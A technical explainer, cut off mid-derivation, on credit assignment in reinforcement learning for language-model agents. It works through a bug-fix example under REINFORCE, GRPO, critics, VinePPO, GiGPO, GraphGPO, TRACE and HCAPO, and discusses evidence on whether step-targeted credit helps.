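# Credit assignment in agentic reinforcement learning: deterministic code environments and stochastic ones

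## What credit assignment is in training an agent

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learner's actions earned or lost a reward that arrives later. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely. Developers now train language models this way to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing websites. An agent may take a hundred steps and receive one score at the end.

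Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in the date-parsing code of a software project. It reads the bug report, or issue (step 1), searches the repository (step 2), opens the right file (step 3) and runs the test that fails because of the bug (step 4). It then makes the correct edit (step 5), followed by a needless one that breaks another test (step 6). It reruns only the test from step 4, which now passes (step 7), and submits its work (step 8). The verifier, a program that runs the project's whole test suite on the result, finds that the other test fails, and the score is 0. The score alone doesn't show that most of the work was good, that the edit at step 6 caused the failure, or that a fuller check at step 7 would have caught it.

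Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961 for programs that learn games such as chess, where the only sure signal is a win or a loss. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects six later restatements and finds that they all converge on his question of how to share out the credit when "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky considered the simplest answer, giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions were nearly independent, and that machines built on it would be weak problem solvers. As a cautionary example, he cited a program of Friedberg's that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs by reinforcing the individual instructions that appeared in successful ones. On extremely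 simple problems, it took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to crediting instructions individually, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

### The task as a decision process

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, a distribution ρ of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

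In the date-parsing task, a state is everything that can still affect the outcome: the files in the repository, any running processes, and the text the model has read and written so far. The agent sees only part of the state, which matters when the hidden part determines the result. An action is one step, such as a search or a file edit. The policy π(a | s) is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A trajectory τ is the full record of one attempt, with every observation, action and result in order. Its return R(τ) is the total reward, and because these tasks always end, trainers can skip discounting by setting the discount factor γ to 1. The return of the eight-step trajectory is then the verifier's score, 0.

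A step consists of many tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any credit given to the step applies to all of them.

### The policy gradient

The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Training changes θ so as to raise the expected return, J = E[R(τ)], where E stands for the average over the trajectories that the current policy would produce. The trainer needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. Write the average as a sum over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability p(τ):

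J = Σ p(τ) R(τ), and so ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ)

Nobody can add up all trajectories, and the second sum is not an average that a sample of attempts could estimate. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns it into one:

∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The probability of a trajectory is a product in which the policy and the environment take turns:

p(τ) = ρ(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) ⋯

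The logarithm makes this product a sum. The terms with ρ and P do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms survive:

∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This method runs the agent, records the return, finds for each step the change in θ that would make that step's action more likely, and moves θ in that direction in proportion to the return. Ronald Williams published it in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Much of its appeal is that it requires no knowledge of how the environment works. The environment's chance events drop out of the gradient terms but still affect R(τ), so some of what the method credits to the agent is luck.

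In the simplest form of the theory, the same R(τ) multiplies every step. This is even credit, because each step of a trajectory gets an equal share of the praise or blame. One refinement is to credit a step only with the rewards that come after it, since an action can't change the past. This helps in a game that awards points along the way, but it changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward comes after every step.

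With returns of 0 and 1, the formula as it stands also learns nothing directly from a failure, because it multiplies every step of the failed repair by 0. In practice trainers subtract a baseline b from the return and use R(τ) − b. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the attempt in question. For any state s,

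Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so a baseline b that is the same for every action contributes zero to the policy gradient on average.

The baseline changes how noisy the gradient estimate is. For example, a policy with one parameter might choose between two actions with equal probability, where the first returns 101 and the second 100. In the usual parametrisation, ∇log π is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient of either +50.5 or −50. The average is the correct gradient, +0.25, but estimating it accurately would take a great many samples. With b = 100.5, both samples give exactly +0.25.

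### Value and advantage

The best baseline would follow the agent's situation, because a return of 0 means one thing from a hopeless state and another from a promising one. Hence the value of a state, V(s), which is the return expected on average from s under the current policy. With returns of 0 and 1 it is simply the probability of success from there. Q(s, a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The difference is the advantage,

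A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better an action is, on average, than what the policy usually does in the same state. If the agent goes on to succeed in 45% of attempts from the state just before step 5, and in 80% once it has made the correct edit, the edit has an advantage of +0.35.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several quantities that can replace R(τ) in the policy gradient without changing its expected value, among them the total return, the return minus a baseline, Q and the advantage. The advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. Using it raises the probability of an action exactly when that action is better than the policy's default behavior. A trainer doesn't know the advantage and has to estimate it. Much of the research on credit assignment develops ways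 to estimate it for each step, so that a step gets credit for its own effect instead of the same credit as every other step.

### GRPO, with eight attempts

The older way to estimate advantages was to train a second network, the value model or critic, to predict V(s). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every earlier token when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. The paper's replacement, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline.

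If the agent tries the date-parsing task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean return is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failed attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO applies that number to every token of every step in the attempt. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the eight returns, about 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither distinguishes useful steps from harmful ones.

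The group mean includes the attempt being judged, which breaks the condition on baselines but is harmless. If the baseline were the mean of the other seven attempts, a success would get +0.857 and a failure −0.286, and the GRPO figures are exactly seven eighths of these. Han and Hu show that the factor is always (G − 1)/G for a group of G attempts, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it.

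Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard tasks, because their returns have a small spread, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. For a task with four successes in eight attempts, the division doubles all credit, while for a task with one success in eight it triples it. The original objective also divides by the number of tokens in each attempt, so a failure twice as long gets half the penalty per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed removing both divisions. In its experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems without them no longer produced ever longer answers, and its incorrect answers became much shorter. Under either version, a task that the agent always or never solves contributes nothing, since every return equals the mean.

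GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training used 64 sampled answers to each question, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Agents are trained under very different conditions, but *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes GRPO, with one advantage for the whole trajectory, as a common foundation for training them.

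### What happens to the correct edit

The table compares the credit from GRPO with the true advantages for the failed repair. The success probabilities are invented, and each action is assumed to have only one possible result, so any change in probability across a step is due only to the agent's choice.

| Step | Action | Chance of success before | Chance after | Advantage | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
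| 1 | Reads the issue | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Searches | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Opens the right file | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Runs the failing test | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| 5 | Makes the correct edit | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| 6 | Makes the needless edit | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| 7 | Reruns only the first test | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
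| 8 | Submits | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Reading the issue has an advantage of zero because the agent almost always does it. The correct edit is the best step in the trajectory, but GRPO makes it less likely, penalizing it as much as the edit that ruined the attempt. The opposite error occurs in the two successful attempts, where even a pointless search or lucky mistake receives an advantage of +0.75. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes these as the two cases in which outcome-based credit conflicts with what a step did, and *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) identifies the same problem in current group-based methods.

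GRPO does not teach the agent to avoid correct edits, because they earn positive credit on average. In the table, four in five attempts that make the correct edit at this point succeed, so its average credit is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.25 = +0.55. The needless edit leads to success one time in five and averages −0.05. The policy's usual behaviour in that state averages +0.55, so the needless edit's advantage is the difference, −0.60. Giving every step in an attempt the same credit is therefore right on average, though often wrong for a single attempt. Whether that matters depends on how many attempts the trainer can run and how many other decisions add noise to the same credit. Eight attempts are few, and two of them will seldom pass through exactly the same state, so most of the averaging has to happen across tasks, using the similarities between steps that the network has learned to represent.

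### How long the trajectories are

Schulman and colleagues observed that the noise in the policy gradient grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. The lengths involved have grown enormously. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives these typical ranges:

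| Kind of task | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), single answer | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), single answer | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Hardest competition problems (AIME), single answer | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated shopping and household tasks (WebShop, ALFWorld) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on realistic websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
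| Repairs in real code repositories (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |

A return of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information in every row of the table. There is no fixed rule for how fast the noise rises with length because, as Zhang points out, it depends on the baseline, the mix of trajectories and how the gradient terms of different actions vary together. But the survey cites one failure consistent with the worry. In a project called RAGEN, agents that received feedback only at the end of each attempt settled into safe, repetitive behaviour.

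Measurements on SWE-bench agree with the survey's range for steps. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median attempt took 39 to 42 steps for a 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 for a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family. The number of steps depends on the task and on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. Without the harness's planning component, the smaller model's median fell to 5 steps, and most of its attempts ended before any edit. The larger model's median rose to 108.

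Newer tasks are much longer than those in the table. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents software projects that take hours, and the text fed to the model over one attempt ran from millions to hundreds of millions of tokens. These counts overstate the number of decisions because the harness resends the accumulated history with every call. The models' output, the only part that receives credit in training, was about 0.5% of the total. Some of that output did not deserve credit. In one attempt, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. If an attempt like that passed its tests during training, GRPO would reward every one of those calls.

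## How a final reward is attributed to individual steps

Many methods replace GRPO's single number per attempt with targeted credit, which varies from step to step according to an estimate of what each step contributed. The estimate can come from a learned prediction, from extra attempts, from comparing the attempts already made, or from a language model's assessment. In the failed repair, GRPO gives −0.25 to both the correct edit at step 5 and the needless edit at step 6. A perfect estimate of the advantage would give +0.35 to the correct edit and −0.60 to the needless one.

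### Predicting the value of each state

The oldest approach uses a critic, the value-predicting network that GRPO dropped. The trainer runs many attempts and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns. A step's credit then comes from the predictions on either side of it:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward received at step t, and δ is the temporal-difference error, the change in expected return across the step. With no intermediate rewards and γ = 1, a perfect critic would give every step of the failed repair its true advantage.

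Real critics are imperfect, and any error in V goes straight into δ. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, relies less on any single prediction. It adds in the temporal-difference errors of later steps, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + ⋯

At λ = 0 only the step's own error counts. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R(τ) − V(sₜ), the final return minus the prediction made before the step. For the failed repair, a perfect critic would give these credits:

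| λ | Step 5, correct edit | Step 6, needless edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.35 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | +0.01 | −0.69 |
| 0.95 | −0.40 | −0.79 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.80 |

As λ rises, the correct edit gets more of the blame for what came after it. Credit at λ = 1 is still right on average, as it is when every step gets equal credit, but a high λ requires enough attempts to average out the noise. A low λ depends instead on a good critic.

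A critic needs no saved states or reruns, and it can learn an average over random outcomes, but it is hard to train one that is accurate. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) examined the critics that PPO, the standard critic-based algorithm, trains on mathematics problems. These critics often misjudged intermediate states and were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. That may explain why dropping the critic, as GRPO does, does so little harm. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* lists success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model of 54.4% with PPO and 77.9% with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were much closer, at 80.4% and 83.3%.

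### Sampling continuations

A trainer can also measure the value of a state by returning to it and letting the agent try again. This is the method of VinePPO. For each state in an attempt, the current policy produces K new continuations, η₁ to η_K, and their average return serves as the value:

V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) Σ R(ηₖ)

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate the value of each state, and the policy still learns from the original attempt. To save computation, VinePPO computes one advantage for each reasoning step and applies it to every token in that step. The gradient estimate is unbiased even with a single continuation per state, though more continuations make it less noisy.

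Running ten continuations from each of the eight states in the failed repair would require 80 extra partial attempts. The estimate would be +0.35 for step 5, with a standard error of about 0.20, and −0.60 for step 6, with a standard error of about 0.18. That is precise enough to detect the needless edit at step 6 and usually the correct edit at step 5. The +0.05 for running the failing test at step 4 would be too small to distinguish from noise. Reducing its standard error to 0.025 would take nearly 800 continuations from each of the states before and after the step.

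VinePPO assumes that the trainer can return to any intermediate state. This is easy for a written solution to a mathematics problem, because the state is the text so far, which the trainer can feed back to the model. Zhang warns that re-fed text may still not reproduce the model's exact internal state, and recommends that trainers repeat nominally identical branches to see how much they differ. An agent's state also includes files, processes and remote services. Feeding back the text does not restore these, although a trainer can restore a code repository from a saved copy.

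The second formula also requires a deterministic environment, as Kazemnejad and colleagues point out in a footnote. The change in value equals the action's advantage when the action alone determines the next state, but it also includes luck when chance plays a part.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several other methods on two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The extra sampling generally made each round of training slower, but VinePPO reached the other methods' best scores in as little as a third of the time. Most reasoning steps hardly changed the measured chance of a correct answer. In one solution, only one step mattered, and the model always reached the correct answer after it.

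This kind of sampling takes more compute with agents, because every continuation has to rerun tool calls as well as generate text. Zhang cites AgentPRM, which trains a critic on whole turns for this reason and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling steps by sampling continuations.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GRPO already runs several attempts at each task, and some of them pass through the same state. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in place of new continuations. Their method, GiGPO, collects every action that any attempt took from a given state and compares the returns that followed:

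A_S(aₜ) = Rₜ − mean of R over all actions taken from the same state

Rₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards, and the trainer may divide the result by the group's standard deviation. The full credit, which *State2State* (2026) writes out compactly, adds this term to the credit for the whole attempt:

A(aₜ) = A_E(τ) + w · A_S(aₜ)

A_E is the GRPO advantage and w is a weight. In an example from a simulated shop, one attempt opens the second item on a results page, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another attempt clicks to the next page of results and fails. All three clicks start from the same page. Discounting makes the early click on the second item worth slightly less than the later click on the first, so GiGPO ranks the click on the first item highest, then the second item, then the next page. The bookkeeping adds less than 0.002% to training time.

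Suppose that five of the eight repair attempts reach the same state just before step 5. Three make the correct edit, and two make different, wrong edits and fail. Of the three, two then run the full test suite and succeed, while the third is the failed repair, which makes a needless edit instead. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the five attempts average 0.4, so the correct edit gets a step-level credit of +0.6 in each successful attempt and −0.4 in the failed one. The needless edit is compared with the two decisions to run the full suite from the same state. These three attempts average 0.67, so the needless edit gets 0 − 0.67 = −0.67. GiGPO penalises the needless edit more than the correct edit before it, but it still penalises both because it calculates each action's credit from the final return of its own attempt.

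GraphGPO, the method of *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, removes that dependence. The paper estimates that early in training on ALFWorld about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not. GraphGPO merges identical states from all the attempts into one graph, in which each observed action is an arrow from one state to the next. It then finds the shortest observed route from each state to success:

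d(s) = min [ c(s, a) + d(s′) ], with d = 0 at success

The minimum is over the arrows that leave s, and c is the cost of an action, set to 1 in the experiments. A state with no observed route to success gets a distance one greater than the largest finite one. An action gets a reward of ω^(d(s′) + c), where ω is between 0 and 1, so actions on shorter routes get larger rewards. GraphGPO compares this reward with those of the other arrows leaving the same state and divides by their standard deviation.

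In the repair, the state after the correct edit is two steps from success, because the other two attempts ran the suite and submitted from there. Neither of the two wrong edits leads to success. The correct edit therefore gets +1.41 for any value of ω, even in the attempt that failed. The needless edit doesn't lead to success either, so it gets −1, while running the suite gets +1. GraphGPO then adds the GRPO credit for the whole failed attempt, which is −0.58 after division by the standard deviation. The totals are +0.84 for the correct edit and −1.58 for the needless one.

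Two propositions support the method, and both assume a deterministic environment. One shows that actions on shorter routes get more credit, and the other shows that the graph-based reward varies no more than the attempt's return. Determinism matters because the agent can then repeat any route it has observed. In a stochastic environment, a single lucky success can make a poor state look close to the goal.

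Even without randomness, distance to the goal is a questionable measure of how good a step is. If one attempt passed by submitting its work right after the correct edit, running the test suite first would count as a detour, even though it helps an error-prone agent catch its mistakes. *Back to the Definition* (2026) describes GraphGPO's reward as heuristic because it is based on the assumption that good actions shorten the path to the goal. The paper's own method also uses a graph but estimates advantages from their standard definition, and it outperformed GraphGPO on several agent benchmarks.

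Both GiGPO and GraphGPO depend on what counts as the same state. According to *STAPO* (2026), trainers match structured observations exactly and free text by similarity. In the repair, if the state includes everything the agent has read, two attempts will hardly ever share a state, and an action with nothing to compare it with gets no step-level credit. If the state includes only the contents of the files, every attempt stays in the same state until its first edit. The method would then compare a search by an agent that has not found the bug with an edit by an agent that has. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) makes the general objection that grouping by repeated states can mix decisions that follow different amounts of progress.

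The benchmarks suit these methods better than a repository does. In the GraphGPO experiments, the agent remembered only its last two steps, and the trainer identified states by the deterministic parts of each observation. Success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model, and for a 3-billion-parameter vision model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, were:

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
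| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 83.3% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 75.0% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| Sokoban | 67.1% | 76.9% | 87.0% |

The largest gain from using the whole graph came in Sokoban, a fully deterministic game. GiGPO did worse than GRPO, however, at searching large document collections. In *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.5 on four search benchmarks when trained with GiGPO and 29.5 when trained with GRPO, and a 30-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference may be partly noise, but one would expect such a gap where agents phrase their queries freely and rarely return to the same state.

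### Scoring the change in predicted success

Another way to avoid the need for matching states is to train a model to predict the final return from an unfinished attempt, and to credit each step with the change in that prediction. The idea goes back to RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019. Zhang gives its rule as

cₜ = R̂(s₀…sₜ) − R̂(s₀…sₜ₋₁)

where R̂ is the prediction of a sequence model that reads everything up to the given point. A perfect predictor would credit steps 5 and 6 exactly as a perfect critic would. Adding up the credits cancels all the intermediate predictions. In the failed repair they sum to 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so RUDDER would divide among the eight steps the amount that GRPO gives to each of them.

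RUDDER needs neither restored states nor a deterministic environment, but its credit is only as good as its predictor. TRACE replaces the trained predictor with a frozen copy of the initial policy and a known correct answer. After each tool call, the frozen model computes how probable the correct answer y* would be as the next thing in the transcript. Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability per token of y* after k tool calls. The remaining gap and the value of the state are

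dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε and Vₖ = log(d₀ / dₖ)

where ε is a small constant, 0.1 in training. The credit for the next tool call is the change in value:

δₖ = Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A call that halves the gap earns a credit of log 2, or 0.69, regardless of the gap's initial size. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore earns 0.69, while the same absolute reduction from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The intermediate gaps cancel when the credits are added up, so an agent cannot raise its total by making redundant searches.

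A useful search may return only a list of links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own δ and those of the next two calls. The δs no longer cancel exactly, but some credit passes back to the search. The trainer adds this average, at a lower weight, to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed collection of documents, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 after GRPO and 35.6 after TRACE. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. In a separate comparison, the smaller model scored 32.4 when steps were credited with the raw change in log-probability and 35.5 with the log-ratio, so most of the gain over GRPO depended on how the method scaled progress. With the longest look-ahead window that Tao and colleagues tried, the score fell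 to 28.9, below GRPO's.

TRACE suits questions with short, known answers. The date-parsing bug has no single correct answer because many patches could pass the tests, but a trainer could use the project's official patch as y*. The correct edit at step 5 would probably earn positive credit, because it puts similar code into the transcript. The needless edit at step 6 could get credit near zero, because breaking another test need not make the official patch less predictable. The frozen model measures how close the transcript is to an answer, but a repair can fail even when its transcript contains the whole answer.

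### Judging steps after the outcome is known

A judge that knows how an attempt ended has an advantage over a critic that has to predict it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build their method, HCAPO, on this idea. It multiplies the return by a hindsight ratio:

Q_H = ρ · γ^(T−t) R(τ), where ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes the action, T is the length of the attempt, and h is the probability of the action given that the attempt reached a particular outcome. If the outcome is success, Bayes' rule shows what the ratio means:

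ρ = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

This ratio is 0.80 / 0.45 = 1.78 for the correct edit and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 for the needless edit. In a successful attempt that contained both, the hindsight term would multiply the credit for the correct edit by 1.78 and the credit for the needless edit by 0.25. In the failed repair, R(τ) is 0, so Q_H is 0 for both edits and does not distinguish between them.

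HCAPO approximates this ratio. It adds the successful outcome to the language model's prompt and computes each action's probability under that prompt as a hindsight score. It then divides each score by the average score over the attempt instead of by π(a | s), which can favor predictable actions. For example, the agent almost always reads the bug report, so the true ratio for that action is close to 1. Its hindsight score would be high because the action is easy to predict, so HCAPO would give it more than average credit. HCAPO also sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful attempts, so a harmful step in a lucky success keeps the positive credit it gets from GRPO.

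HCAPO nevertheless trained good agents. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, and its WebShop attempts shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The hindsight scoring took only 8.3% of the training time. Tan and colleagues took their comparison figures from the GiGPO paper, which reports 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO and 90.8% and 72.8% for GiGPO. In the GraphGPO experiments, GRPO reached 83.3% and 75.0% with the same base model. GRPO's results therefore differ by six to nine points between the GiGPO and GraphGPO papers, far more than HCAPO's lead over GiGPO.

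A judge's verdict is a prediction because nobody has run the alternative. To measure the effect of the needless edit, a trainer would restore the state before it, let the agent do something else and count how often it then succeeds. The judge estimates that effect from a transcript. The estimate can be right, but it can also rest on a plausible explanation that isn't the real cause, especially when the judge has been given the result. Zhang ranks the evidence for credit in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: comparisons from a restored state, comparisons of logged attempts under explicit causal assumptions, counterfactuals imagined by a model, and predictions. Critics, judges and probability ratios belong in the lower tiers unless someone has checked them against real continuations. Some researchers improve the judge's predictions by giving it information hidden from the agent, but this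 still doesn't measure a step's effect.

### Whether targeting helps

All these methods assume that identifying which steps mattered is useful. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Coverage, Not Targeting* for agents whose work the verifier checks only at the end. Their main experiment used the retail part of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers by looking up and changing records in a shop's database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

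For each random seed, the researchers collected one batch of attempts by an untrained 14-billion-parameter model and trained several copies of the model on it, so the copies differed only in how they used the data. One copy received the usual reward of 0 or 1 for the outcome. For the others, the researchers computed each attempt's advantage from a continuous reward, the share of the required database changes that the attempt got right. The uniform version gave this advantage to every turn. The per-turn version divided it among the turns that moved the database closer to the correct state. The shuffled version assigned the same portions to random turns. If targeting the right turns helps, the shuffled version should do worse than the per-turn one.

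The test score is the average share of the required database changes that the agent made correctly on new tasks:

| Training | Reward | Turns that receive credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.522 |
| Binary | 0 or 1 | All | 0.484 |
| Uniform | Continuous | All | 0.563 |
| Per-turn | Continuous | Those with visible progress | 0.510 |
| Shuffled | Continuous | Random | 0.513 |

Uniform credit beat per-turn credit in all five seeds. The shuffled version ran on only four seeds, where per-turn credit averaged 0.499. The difference between these two was +0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.10. The interval is too wide to prove them equal, but there is no sign that choosing the turns by progress helped. The result does not support ordinary GRPO either, because the binary version also spread credit evenly, as GRPO does, and ended below the untrained model. A reward with three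 levels (0, 0.5 and 1) scored 0.560, so a little information about partial success was enough to prevent this decline.

Zhou and colleagues argue that concentrated credit fails because the verifier doesn't detect most of the steps a task requires. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and then change the database, but only the last action alters anything the verifier checks. In 98% of attempts, all the detectable progress came in a single turn, although success took a sequence of five to eight tool calls. Concentrated credit therefore reinforces only one of the necessary calls, and moving it to a random turn does little further damage.

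They summarise this in a ratio, the verifier information density:

V_d = k / C

Density is k/C, where C is the number of steps in the chain that success requires and k is the number of those steps whose correctness the verifier reveals. On τ²-bench, k is 1 and C is between 5 and 8, so the density is between 0.12 and 0.20, or about 0.15. To find the density at which targeted credit starts to help, the researchers built a small artificial task of 12 turns in which they could set the density. Targeted credit did worse than untargeted credit by 0.43 at a density of 0 and better by 0.36 at a density of 1, with the crossover at about 0.8. For chains of 4 to 10 steps, the crossover stayed between 0.75 and 0.91.

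Concentrating credit was also harmful in further tests. On a second benchmark, BFCL V3, the checker examines the state after every turn and the density is about 0.4. Relative to uniform credit, per-turn credit lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points and shuffled credit lowered it by 3.4. With a model from another family, the loss was 4.8 points over 32 seeds. Another experiment kept the total credit fixed and varied how many turns shared it. Compared with dividing the credit evenly among all turns, putting it all on one turn led to a loss of 4.8 points, and using about three turns led to a loss of 1.7. Using every tool call led to no measurable loss. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that uniform credit performs better only because it gives more credit in total.

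The evidence for the crossover is weaker. It appeared only in the artificial task. When the researchers raised the density for a real 8-billion-parameter model by supplying correct labels, concentrated credit still did no better than uniform credit. The main effect also disappeared for a 4-billion-parameter model that seldom completed the chain, and in a telecom version of the benchmark where the reward reflected too little partial progress.

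All the comparisons with real models cover a single policy update. The researchers chose this because each copy would start collecting different data after one update, which would mix the effect of the data with the effect of the credit. But the usual argument for targeted credit is about whole training runs, in which small improvements in each update can accumulate. The results for VinePPO, GraphGPO and TRACE come from such runs, but they do not establish that targeting helps, because a comparison with GRPO cannot show whether a method gained by picking the right steps or by making larger or denser updates. Zhou and colleagues propose the shuffled control as a standard test to distinguish the two.

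The targeting they tested was also crude. The per-turn rule divides an attempt's advantage according to progress, even when the advantage is negative. Suppose a trainer applied it to the failed repair by running the tests after every edit. The only visible progress is at step 5, where the failing test starts to pass, so the whole penalty for the attempt would fall on the correct edit. A method that estimates each step's advantage would reward step 5 and penalise step 6. GiGPO, GraphGPO, HCAPO and TRACE also add their step-level terms to the credit for the whole attempt, so every step receives some credit. The whole-attempt credit appears to matter, because when the GraphGPO researchers removed it, success rates on Sokoban fell from 76.9% to 62.5% for GiGPO and from 87.0% to 83.1% for GraphGPO.

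The experiments are therefore evidence against concentrating a coarse signal on the few steps where it is visible. They do not show what accurate credit for every step would achieve. Coding agents have the same shortage of information. The standard verifier for SWE-bench runs once, on the finished patch, so k = 1. Running the tests after each edit would give a signal for the two edits in the repair, but not for searching for the right file or opening it, because those steps change nothing that a test can detect. Zhou and colleagues argue that this limit applies to every verifier that checks only changes of state, unless someone supplies labels or a learned judge. Sampled continuations are another way to get this information, because a useful search raises the agent's success rate from that point on even though it changes no files.

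## Separating the agent's choices from luck

In the failed repair, every action had only one possible result. When chance affects results, a good action can lead to failure and a bad one to success. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives an exact formula that splits a return into a starting value, the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of chance. Its first example is a lottery in which two people choose numbers and one of them wins. Both choices had the same expected prize, so the difference in what they won is entirely luck. The split is harder to see when an attempt has a hundred steps and chance can affect what happens after each one.

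### The deterministic case

In a deterministic environment, action aₜ in state sₜ always brings the same reward rₜ and the same next state sₜ₊₁. With the discount factor set to 1, the value of taking the action is Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). Subtracting V(sₜ) gives its advantage:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Now add up the advantages of all T steps. The rewards add up to the return, and every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

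Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) = R(τ) + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + ⋯ + [V(s_end) − V(s_T)]

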